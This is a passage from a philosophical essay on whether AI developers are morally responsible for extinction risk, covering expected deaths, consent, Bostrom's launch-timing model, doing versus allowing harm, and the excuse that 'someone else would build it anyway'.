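Häggström considers how small the chance of extinction would have to be to be acceptable. A chance of one in a million, the same as Edward's estimate, means 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for one commercial product. If we also count future generations, using Nick Bostrom's conservative figure of 10 million billion future people, the same chance means 10 billion expected deaths. Under some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people will settle other galaxies, even a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup> means trillions of expected deaths.

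Häggström distrusts such results. He suspects that each time he crosses a street, his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is greater than one in 10<sup>30</sup>, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. If we took the largest estimates literally, we could hardly justify such ordinary acts. The reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. Häggström thinks that 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he does not treat the figure as proof that the risk is forbidden.

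It is hard to say what is wrong with the multiplication. Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain, or take a 99% chance of saving 100,000. The gamble looks better, and so does each further trade of slightly lower odds for a hundredfold increase in the number saved. But after nearly 1,400 such trades, you have given up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving an unimaginable number. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2024 that every theory has at least one of three unattractive implications: gambles like the last one are worth taking, one of the small trades is not worth making however large the gain, or A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

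Hansson makes a different objection, that the usual argument for multiplying a harm's probability by its size depends on repetition. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because good and bad luck even out over many accidents. That argument does not apply to a choice people make once, and least of all to human extinction, which no number of other decisions could balance out.

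Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person separately, would not add up the deaths. They disagree about whether to judge the act by each person's chances beforehand or by what finally happens to her. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging by what finally happens, but accepts that this seems to forbid many valuable activities. For example, a vaccine that gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death will probably kill about 100 of them, and each of those people would have a much stronger complaint than anyone had beforehand.

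Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A one-in-a-million chance is roughly the risk of dying on a drive of a few hundred miles, though the driver does not also risk the lives of everyone she knows. A developer with good grounds for that estimate could probably justify imposing the risk on each of us if the benefits were large. At Colin's 15%, everyone has a very strong complaint before any harm occurs.

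The puzzles about tiny chances therefore help only people whose estimates are tiny. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% comes to over 800 million expected deaths, and no theory treats one in ten as too small to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Axios similarly compares such estimates to a hypothetical head of safety at Boeing warning passengers of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. It also notes that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That is a reason not to take the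 exact number too seriously, but enormous uncertainty about safety is usually a reason for caution too.

### Two per cent, thirty-five times

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working with OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

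Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 50% at the 35th release and is about 13% after 100.

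Aaronson was describing a single bargain for all of AI, so this does not refute him. But to keep the total risk within his 2% limit over 35 releases, the average risk per release would have to be below 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. The actual risks will not be equal, and a harmless model is some evidence that similar models are safe, though much weaker evidence about a more capable one.

The arithmetic matters for blame because a group of people can reach a level of risk that none of them would have accepted. If every release adds a one in a thousand chance of ending the world, each company can say that its next model is very unlikely to do so, but after 100 releases the total risk is nearly 10%. A developer who asks only about the next model is asking too narrow a question, because she can expect her company and its rivals to build many more.

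### Eight billion vetoes

Exposing someone to a risk is usually permissible if they agree to it. A doctor, for example, explains the dangers of an operation, and a competent patient may refuse it for any reason. Altman seems to need the same permission from everyone whose life he puts at risk.

Häggström doubts that this idea can be extended to large engineering projects. If each person can refuse, a single objector can stop a project, and any project that affects many people will have at least one objector. Hansson describes the result as "a society of stalemates", in which I stop you from heating your house with coal and you stop me from driving. But if nobody has a veto, some people will bear the risk without agreeing to it, and Hansson thinks we should no longer call that informed consent.

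Hansson objects to justifying a risk on the grounds that reasonable people would agree to it, because reasonable people do not all treat risk in the same way. Some mainly want to avoid the worst outcome, while others will gamble if the odds are good. Aaronson might accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for answers to the great questions, but he cannot agree on behalf of the many equally reasonable people who would not accept a tenth of that risk.

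Aaronson questions whether permission is needed at all. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. He has a point, since nobody needs a vote to sell an invention merely because it will change how people live. But the people who built printing presses did not think the presses had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and Aaronson would not accept a risk that high in exchange for the answers AI might provide.

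### What collective consent would need

Häggström concludes that the companies need consent from the public as a whole, if not from each person. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and that we have had no such elections.

That may ask too much. With nuclear power, voters elect a legislature that sets up a regulator with the power to refuse a licence, rather than voting on every power station themselves. A similar arrangement for AI could count as collective consent if the regulator knew what the companies knew and could stop a project before it became dangerous. Including everyone at risk would be harder, since about 96% of people live outside the United States and have no vote there. An international agreement, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would give other governments some say.

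Even a fair vote would not entitle a majority to gamble with the minority's lives. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to guard against extinction by AI, because the right to life obliges them to act on serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. If that is correct, a government could not excuse itself by showing that its voters accepted the risk. A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, likewise asked for a ban on superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

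An accelerator might answer that the public has already consented through its elected representatives, who have heard the warnings and decided not to stop the companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. This is the best case for public consent, at least in America, but it is not a strong one because few Americans vote on the issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

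### What risk would the public accept?

Polling does not suggest that the public has consented to the risk. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), the polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico in mid-September 2026. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know.

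Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news article, reports the same poll's results in six countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country preferred to continue for the sake of significant benefits. In several countries, most people were willing to fall behind other nations if this made AI safer.

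We cannot infer from these answers what probability of catastrophe people would accept, because "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. But the American figures do show that at least 15% of people saw a moderate or greater risk and still did not choose a pause, so some of them may be willing to accept that risk. Public First also asked its questions within days of the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which may have affected the answers.

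Other polls suggest that people would rather have more control over AI than get rid of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. An accelerator can fairly say that the public has not demanded an end to AI, but she cannot claim that it has agreed to a 10% chance of extinction. Even a poll showing such agreement would not be enough to give her permission, since respondents have not studied the risk and cannot hold anyone to the result.

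### Could a good outcome make up for it?

If AI goes well, the survivors might forgive the developers or even be grateful to them, but that would not mean they had consented to the risk. If a surgeon operates on a conscious patient without asking and cures him, the patient can be glad of the cure and still object that the decision was his to make. Had the patient been unconscious and about to die, the surgeon would have had to guess what he wanted. Developers are in the first surgeon's position, because people can be asked whether they accept the risk, and developers have had years to ask them.

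Häggström adds that the complaint about consent would stand even if the AI harmed nobody, because it would probably still overturn the labour market and transform every part of society. Companies that did this without clear democratic approval would have made a decision that belonged to everyone.

The survivors' gratitude is also a poor guide to whether the gamble was fair, since they can express it only if the gamble succeeds. If Colin took the same 15% risk in 100 worlds, people in about 85 of them might thank him, but in most of the others no one would be alive to object.

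## Deaths from building AI and deaths from waiting

If Colin's models would help to cure diseases, then anyone who delays his work also lets some patients die who would otherwise have lived. Accelerators can therefore argue that people who slow AI down are responsible for deaths too. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them.

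There is a serious argument behind the rhetoric. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent all these deaths, bringing it forward by a week would save more than a million people. Soares and Yudkowsky say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Matthew Barnett, the accelerationist who called it a tragedy for people now alive to die of ageing, asks his opponents how bad it would be to delay medicine that would have saved our parents.

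On the Model Penal Code's scale, people who want a delay can look even more culpable than Colin. He thinks there will probably be no catastrophe, whereas someone who expected AI to cure ageing and still campaigned for a ten-year delay would be practically certain that people would die because of the delay. But few campaigners are in this position, because most doubt that AI would go well.

The word "murder" is still too strong. Frances, for example, might campaign for a ban on superintelligence because she fears human extinction. If a laboratory cured cancer without AI, her plan would not have failed, so she does not intend anyone to die of cancer. Neither she nor Colin intends the deaths that the other side complains of, so we can't decide between them by comparing their intentions.

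### The break-even sum

Logan Riggs, commenting on Grace's post, made a simple comparison of the two kinds of death, assuming that AI will end dying if it goes well. About 1% of the world's eight billion people die each year, so a year's delay would mean about 80 million more deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point also saves 80 million lives in expectation. A year's delay is therefore worth it only if it cuts that chance by more than one percentage point.

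The true death rate is a little lower. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The break-even point is slightly lower than the death rate, because AI would have saved the people who die during the delay only if it had gone well. For Colin, who thinks AI has an 85% chance of going well, the break-even point is about 0.64 percentage points.

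Much of the dispute depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at about 4%, and doubts that a one-year pause would lower it much. He thinks engineers make technology safer mainly by deploying it and fixing what goes wrong, which a pause would interrupt. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half if it came at the right time. He would pause once AI systems could do the safety research themselves, and would let people keep using existing systems in the meantime.

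If Greenblatt is right that a two-year pause would halve the risk, the pause passes the test even on Barnett's estimate of 4%. It would remove two percentage points of risk, while two years of deaths are equivalent to about 1.5 points. At Colin's estimate of 15%, it would remove 7.5 points for the same number of deaths. Barnett accepts this kind of reasoning: he would support a year's delay that cut the risk by ten points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. He and Greenblatt could therefore agree about the value of every life and still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about what researchers would achieve during it.

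### Changing the assumptions

AI might prevent only some deaths. If it prevented half of them, the break-even point would fall to just under 0.4 percentage points. The break-even point also depends on how long the people AI saves go on to live. If new medicines gave each of them another ten years, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction, the break-even point measured in years of life would be about 0.2 points.

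New medicines need years of trials, so the cures might arrive ten years after the AI. Delaying the AI by a year would still delay them by a year, so even a short delay could lead to many deaths. The lag between the AI and the cures helps Frances only if doctors would find some of the same cures in the meantime without advanced AI.

Geoffrey Miller, who urged critics to stigmatise the AI industry, pointed out in 2025 that the industry was spending about $200 billion a year on research, compared with less than $10 billion for biomedical research on longevity. He asked whether the larger sum would achieve less if scientists spent it on longevity directly. One reply is that more money does not reliably produce medical progress. Barnett adds that new treatments depend on a wide economy of supporting industries, so he expects more from AI that can do many kinds of work than from specialised medical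 AI. Nobody has tried funding longevity research on the scale Miller proposes, so it is hard to be confident either way.

Counting future generations makes the largest difference. Including the around 2.6 billion children who will be born in the next 20 years lowers the break-even point only to about 0.6, but it falls to 0.07 if extinction would also prevent the lives of 80 billion later people. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10 million billion future people, a year's delay is worth it even if it lowers the risk by less than one in 100 million.

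Barnett replies that people who might live centuries from now are only potential people, whose existence depends on what we choose. If we gave each of them much weight, the eight billion people alive today would hardly count, which he finds ghastly. He also thinks we cannot predict what a pause would do to the world in a million years, and notes that nobody would start a war today for the sake of benefits in a billion years. Finally, he thinks AIs that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the loss would fall mainly on people alive at the time.

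The reply about prediction is the best of these, but it works better against claims about what civilisation will be like than about whether humans will exist. If humanity dies out this century, we can predict fairly confidently that no humans will live in the next one. One can also care about extinction without multiplying by 10 million billion. Most people would probably think it worse than eight billion separate deaths, even if they could not say how much worse.

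In the same discussion, participants guessed what exchange rate ordinary people would accept. Barnett thought it was close to one percentage point of risk for each year, because societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt guessed 0.1 points, noting that people spend even less on preventing ageing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought society would accept only 0.01 points. The guesses differ by a factor of 100, but two of the three are well below what the simple sum allows.

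### Bostrom's model

Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the argument for speed. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease certainly will.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

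Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance, *m* the yearly death rate before the launch and *n* the rate after it. Waiting pays as long as

*rP* > *m*(1 − *P*) − *n*

The left side is the risk that a year's safety work removes. On the right is the chance of dying during that year, counted only if AI would have gone well, minus a small credit for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. This is the break-even sum again, with the credit added. Some of the resulting waiting times are:

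| How fast the risk falls | Risk of 5% today | Risk of 20% today | Risk of 50% today | Risk of 80% today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 1% of itself a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| By 10% of itself a year | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% of itself a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress in reducing the risk can favour an early launch, even a very dangerous one, because waiting gains little. In the model, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people wait eight months and then launch with the risk still at nearly 19%.

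That result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5% a year, because that rate, if constant, gives an average of 40 years left to live. But the real rate is currently about 0.75%, because the world's population is fairly young. With that figure, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. Eight months is much too short, though 11 years is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

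Bostrom tests other assumptions himself. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years if people value each year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. He also considers risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. This lengthens the waits somewhat. A breakthrough against ageing that did not depend on superintelligence could justify waiting 50 years, but he says little about how likely one is, although that directly affects the choice.

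In the more realistic versions, safety work speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can examine it directly and use it in their work. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His results therefore give accelerators only partial support, since they don't justify hurrying through the last stage as well.

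Bostrom also finds that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than the young and comfortable. If we give extra weight to the worst off, as many people think we should, the best launch date moves earlier. It moves later if we think that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life. He rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a year of life for excellent health.

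In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, measures what is good for them almost entirely by their well-being, and leaves out what they want. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what risk of extinction they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that the paper does not mention consent.

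Bostrom says he is examining only one point of view, and that his results do not support any particular policy. In earlier work he argued that if we count all future people, even very long delays can be worthwhile. Häggström replies that a researcher is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the other for later. That seems a little harsh, because working out what follows from one moral view is a normal part of philosophy. But he is right that the 97% figure would be dangerous if a politician took it as a guide. It concerns only when a gamble raises average life expectancy, and raising the average does not by itself entitle anyone to gamble with other people's lives.

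### Taking the same risk every year

Critics also object that the 1% exchange rate would be disastrous as a standing policy, because the risk would accumulate as it does over repeated model releases. If humanity accepted a 1% chance of extinction each year to save lives through faster progress, its chance of survival would drop below one half after 69 years, which is within a single lifetime.

Accelerators can reply that nobody needs to take the risk twice. They want to take it to end disease and ageing, and once AI has done that, no comparable benefit remains to justify another such risk. If only one person in 1,400 died each year after that, about 0.07% of the population would die during a year's delay to some further technology, so a 1% risk would no longer be worth taking to avoid the delay.

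This is a good reply if the cures arrive together after one dangerous step. It is weaker if progress comes in many steps that each add some danger and cure a few more diseases, because the death rate would stay high and people would still have a reason to take the next risk. Companies release new models every few months, so the second possibility is at least as realistic.

### Doing harm and allowing it

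So far we have counted a death from AI and a death from waiting as equally bad. Many philosophers would object that people who accelerate AI may kill others, whereas people who wait only let others die.

Philippa Foot, who described the man in the cave mouth, illustrated the difference with a pair of rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people from the tide when you learn that another person is in danger elsewhere, and you cannot save him and still reach the five in time. In the second, a man lies trapped on the narrow road, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. If you save the five, one person dies in either case. Most people think that you may leave the man in the first case but may not drive over the man in the second.

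If you drove over him, you would be doing harm, because you would start the sequence of events that kills him. If you left the other man, you would be allowing harm, because the tide was already threatening him and you didn't stop it. You don't intend a death in either case.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters in itself. James Rachels (1975) compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, although he only allowed the death. But both men wanted the boy dead, and Jones could have saved him by lifting his head out of the water. The distinction might matter little in such a wicked case and still matter a lot on Foot's road, where nobody wants anyone to die.

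If the distinction matters, the two charges are not symmetrical. Accelerators will have helped to start what killed everyone if AI does so, whereas campaigners for a pause do not give cancer to a woman who dies of it during the pause. Another commenter on Grace's post imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. The drug greatly increases the girl's life expectancy, but her mother would be furious, and almost everyone would agree with her mother. If the mother refuses the drug and her daughter dies at 80, we would not say the mother killed her.

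Colin therefore has to show more than a net saving of lives. If we required, say, five times as much benefit to justify causing a death as to justify allowing one, a year's delay would be worth it even if it reduced the risk by only about 0.15 percentage points. Nobody can defend an exact multiple, but no reasonable one would support Frances in every case. If the extra danger were one in a million, as Edward believes, building AI now would kill 8,000 people in expectation, while waiting a year would let up to 62 million die. It would be very hard to justify letting so many people die to avoid so small a risk.

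Barnett does not find the distinction compelling. He is mostly a consequentialist, though he gives special weight to people who already exist. If someone stopped a cure for his cancer from being developed and he died, he would think they had harmed him, whatever they called it. This is hard to dispute from the patient's point of view, since she loses her life either way. But we are also asking what one person may do to another, and the victim's loss does not settle that, since the man on Foot's road and the man left to the tide lose equally.

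### Is a ban more like killing or letting die?

Frances may not be entitled to say that she merely allows deaths. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not kill the patients who die without it. But Frances wants the government to stop other people from finding cures. Barnett compares this to holding a gun to a surgeon's head so that he cannot save his patient, and says that the difference between forcibly preventing progress and declining to pursue it matters a great deal for blame. He is probably right, though it is an odd thing for him to say, because the difference is closely related to the one he rejects. (He could answer that it affects whom we blame but not which policy is best.)

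Jeff McMahan (1993) described a man who jumps from a burning building. A firefighter has placed a net below him, but the man's enemy pulls it away and he dies. The enemy has killed him, even though the fire drove him to jump and hitting the ground caused his fatal injuries. If the firefighter had moved the net himself to catch two other people, he would only have let the man die. The distinction depends partly on who provided the help. People may usually withdraw their own help, but someone who removes another person's help can be guilty of killing.

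By this standard, an engineer who resigns from an AI company withdraws her own help, while a government that bans AI removes somebody else's. Frances campaigns for the ban, so she is trying to bring about something closer to the enemy's removal of the net. She can reply that the net was already in place and would have worked, while the AI that might cure cancer does not exist yet and may never cure anything. This difference weakens the comparison but does not defeat it, because if a company were a year away from a safe and certain cure, stopping it by force would be very like pulling away the net.

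Her better reply concerns the danger to other people. Suppose you are about to drive over the trapped man to save the five people from drowning, and I block the road. The five drown because I stopped you, but I have not murdered them, because you were not entitled to save them by killing him. Likewise, stopping Barnett's surgeon is not murder if his treatment has a 15% chance of releasing a plague that would kill the whole city. A person who stops him, with a gun if necessary, is protecting the city, even though the patient dies.

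Whether Frances wrongs the patients depends largely on whether the companies are morally permitted to take the risk. If the risk is tiny and the cures are near, she would be stopping a rescue that people have every right to carry out, but if the risk is as high as Colin estimates, she would be stopping the companies from endangering everyone. So we cannot justify acceleration by first establishing that a ban kills people.

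Frances must also take as much care over her beliefs as we ask of Diane. If she has never considered how many people might die because of a delay, she is negligent in much the same way as an engineer who has never read the arguments about extinction. A ban could also fail to make anyone safer, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and use up the public's patience, push the work into military projects or less careful countries, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap later. It might also become permanent by default, so that the cures never come. None of this shows that Frances is wrong to campaign, but she can foresee these results as easily as Colin can foresee his, so she should take them into account when deciding what kind of ban to ask for.

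## "Someone else would build it anyway"

Colin also tells his critics that if he resigned, his company would give his job to someone else, and that if the company closed, its rivals would train much the same models a little later. Philosophers call this replaceability, meaning that if one person had not contributed, another would have.

"Someone else would build it anyway" can mean at least three things. Colin might mean that he would not be a cause of a catastrophe, because it would have happened without him. He might admit that he would be a cause but say that his choice makes no difference to whether it happens. Or he might say that he makes a catastrophe less likely, because whoever replaced him would be less careful. He can't consistently make the last two claims, since making a catastrophe less likely is making a difference, but people who use the phrase often switch between them.

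### Two assassins

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. If a gardener lights a fire that spreads to her neighbour's shed, she caused the damage because the shed would still be standing if she had not lit it. This but-for test goes wrong when two causes are each enough to produce the result. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses two assassins who shoot a man at the same moment, each hitting him in the heart. The man would still have died if either one had not fired, so the but-for test implies that neither assassin caused his death. That can't be right, because nobody else was shooting.

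The York group's test handles the case better. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Beckers counts a set as sufficient if it guarantees the result whatever happens outside the set. One assassin's shot guarantees the death by itself. Removing that shot leaves nothing in the set to guarantee the death, so the shot is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other shot, so both assassins caused the death.

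Colin's replacement has not started work, so a closer comparison is with a reserve assassin who will fire only if his partner loses his nerve. The partner fires and kills the victim. The victim would have died anyway, but the reserve assassin did nothing to him, and nobody would accept the partner's excuse that a colleague was standing by. Likewise, if an AI that Colin helped to train kills everyone, his rivals' unfinished models played no part in the deaths, so Colin can't say that he caused nothing, though he may have other excuses.

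Sometimes one party's choice is necessary for the harm to happen. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) borrows an example of two factories on a river, in which the fish die only if both factories pollute, so either factory could save them by keeping its own waste out of the water. Part of the danger from AI may be like this. Suppose two companies would each test their models thoroughly if they had no competitor, and each cuts corners only because the other is close behind. If one dropped out, the other would still build the AI, but more safely. It would then be true that someone else would build it anyway, but this would excuse very little.

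### George's job

In 1973, Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a replaceable worker. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. He is in poor health, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The older man replies that the research will continue without him, and that the post would otherwise go to someone without scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

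Utilitarians, who want whatever does the most good overall, seem bound to say that George should take the job. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that finding it obvious was even worse. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around, and we can't reasonably expect him to drop it because of what another chemist would do.

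Williams's argument is a better defence of people who refuse than a criticism of people who accept, because an engineer who has never objected to AI betrays no commitment by working on it. But Williams does show that a person can't settle what she may do merely by predicting what somebody else will do if she refuses.

The prediction is also rarely quite true. If Colin is good at his job, his replacement will probably be a little slower. If his work brings a catastrophe forward by one week, eight billion people each lose a week of life. That is about 150 million years in total, as much as if nearly four million people each lost 40 years. Somebody might also have found the problem in that extra week.

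This argument is particularly awkward for accelerators, because most of them do their work to make a difference. An investor can't consistently claim that her money will bring a cure forward by a year and that the same money changes nothing. If someone else would have supplied the dangerous model at the same time, someone else would have supplied the cure too, so she can't use the cure to justify the risk.

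### Small differences and shared harms

Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The following week the bandits have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as they were the week before.

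Glover concluded that when 100 such acts are needed to cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. This is a good reply to an engineer who says her part in a large project is too small to count. It doesn't fully answer Colin, whose excuse is that someone else would have done his part, because the villagers lose just as many beans if one bandit stays at home and a new recruit takes his place.

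For such cases, Glover considered the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's idea that even if lies come to rule the world, one should not help them do so. Glover doubted that avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing was worth much in itself. He gave more weight to the side effects of refusing, since one person's refusal can make it easier for others to refuse.

Derek Parfit gave a more direct reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act on its own makes nobody worse off. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. In the case of the two simultaneous assassins, that group includes both. If five companies are each about to build an AI that would kill everyone, the group is all five, and none of them can excuse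 itself on the grounds that the other four would have done it anyway. A person who delivers lunch to the companies is not in the group, because the five could have prevented the deaths without him.

Parfit's principle is less helpful to a company that knows the other four will never stop, because the company might do some good by staying in the race, and the principle does not settle whether it should stay. Beckers suggests a helpful order of priority, in which a person first makes the bad outcome as unlikely as possible and then, if two choices are equally good in that respect, picks the one that makes her less likely to be a cause of it.

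If George's decision has no effect on the weapons, he should therefore stay out. He has a reason to contribute to the harm they cause only if joining would make them less dangerous. A strict consequentialist would reply that George needs the money, so his family gains while nobody loses. But few people would accept that argument from an assassin who needed his fee and whose victim would have been killed anyway. On this view, "it makes no difference" is a bad reason for taking part in something terrible, because it admits that taking part does no good.

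### The mice

People seem to find it easier to take part in something harmful when their own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money if they agreed to the killing of mice. Some subjects decided alone about the life of one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. A significantly larger share of people agreed to the killing in groups than alone. Falk and colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment about charity, and traced it largely to people's beliefs about whether their choice would matter.

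In a group of eight where the mice die if anyone takes the money, each person has good reason to believe that their own choice probably won't change the outcome. If each of the other seven is as likely as not to take the money, all seven will refuse only once in 128 times, and otherwise the mice will die whatever the eighth person does. More mice die under this rule even if nobody becomes more willing to kill. When half of the subjects are willing, about half of the mice die if people decide alone, but 255 groups out of 256 will contain at least one person who takes the money. AI development is similar if a single careless company is enough to cause a catastrophe.

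A small chance of making a difference can matter a great deal, because a refusal in the group might save eight mice instead of one. Suppose each of the other seven people has a one in five chance of taking the money. All seven then refuse about 21% of the time, so the eighth person's refusal saves about 1.7 mice on average, more than she could save alone. An engineer whose resignation had a one in a million chance of preventing human extinction would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Her resignation would almost certainly not change the outcome, but it would reduce the risk.

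### A more careful builder

The older chemist also told George that his replacement would be worse. Leaders of AI companies who worry about catastrophe rely on this claim most. If true, it is a much better defence than the others, because it would justify their work and not merely excuse it.

Whether a laboratory raises or lowers the risk of human extinction from AI depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk is 20% with the laboratory in the race. If the risk would have been 19% without the laboratory, its presence adds 80 million expected deaths. If the risk would have been 21%, its presence prevents the same number. The laboratory could have the same staff, models and published safety research in both cases.

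Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks his company is on the right side of this line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says a company that built AI carefully could make the whole industry less dangerous than it would be without that company. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

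There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have done so since. The frameworks have also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But it is hard to say how much these developments have lowered the risk of extinction, and Anthropic has also added to that risk. Amodei admits that a company in the lead has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

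The philosopher Carlsmith made the comparison in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI. He imagined the industry with and without the company, and felt worse about the version without it. He added that one should also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that he was less sure than he would like to be that the company did more good than harm. This is an honest way to make the judgment but a rough one, since nobody can tell 19% from 21% by imagining two versions of an industry.

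The people who make this estimate usually have an interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and concludes that someone else should set the industry's pace. Amodei's estimate could still be right, and Karpf is willing to grant that his concern is genuine. But an interested person's estimate is weaker evidence than a disinterested person's, especially when an error of two percentage points would turn a benefit of 80 million lives into a loss of the same size.

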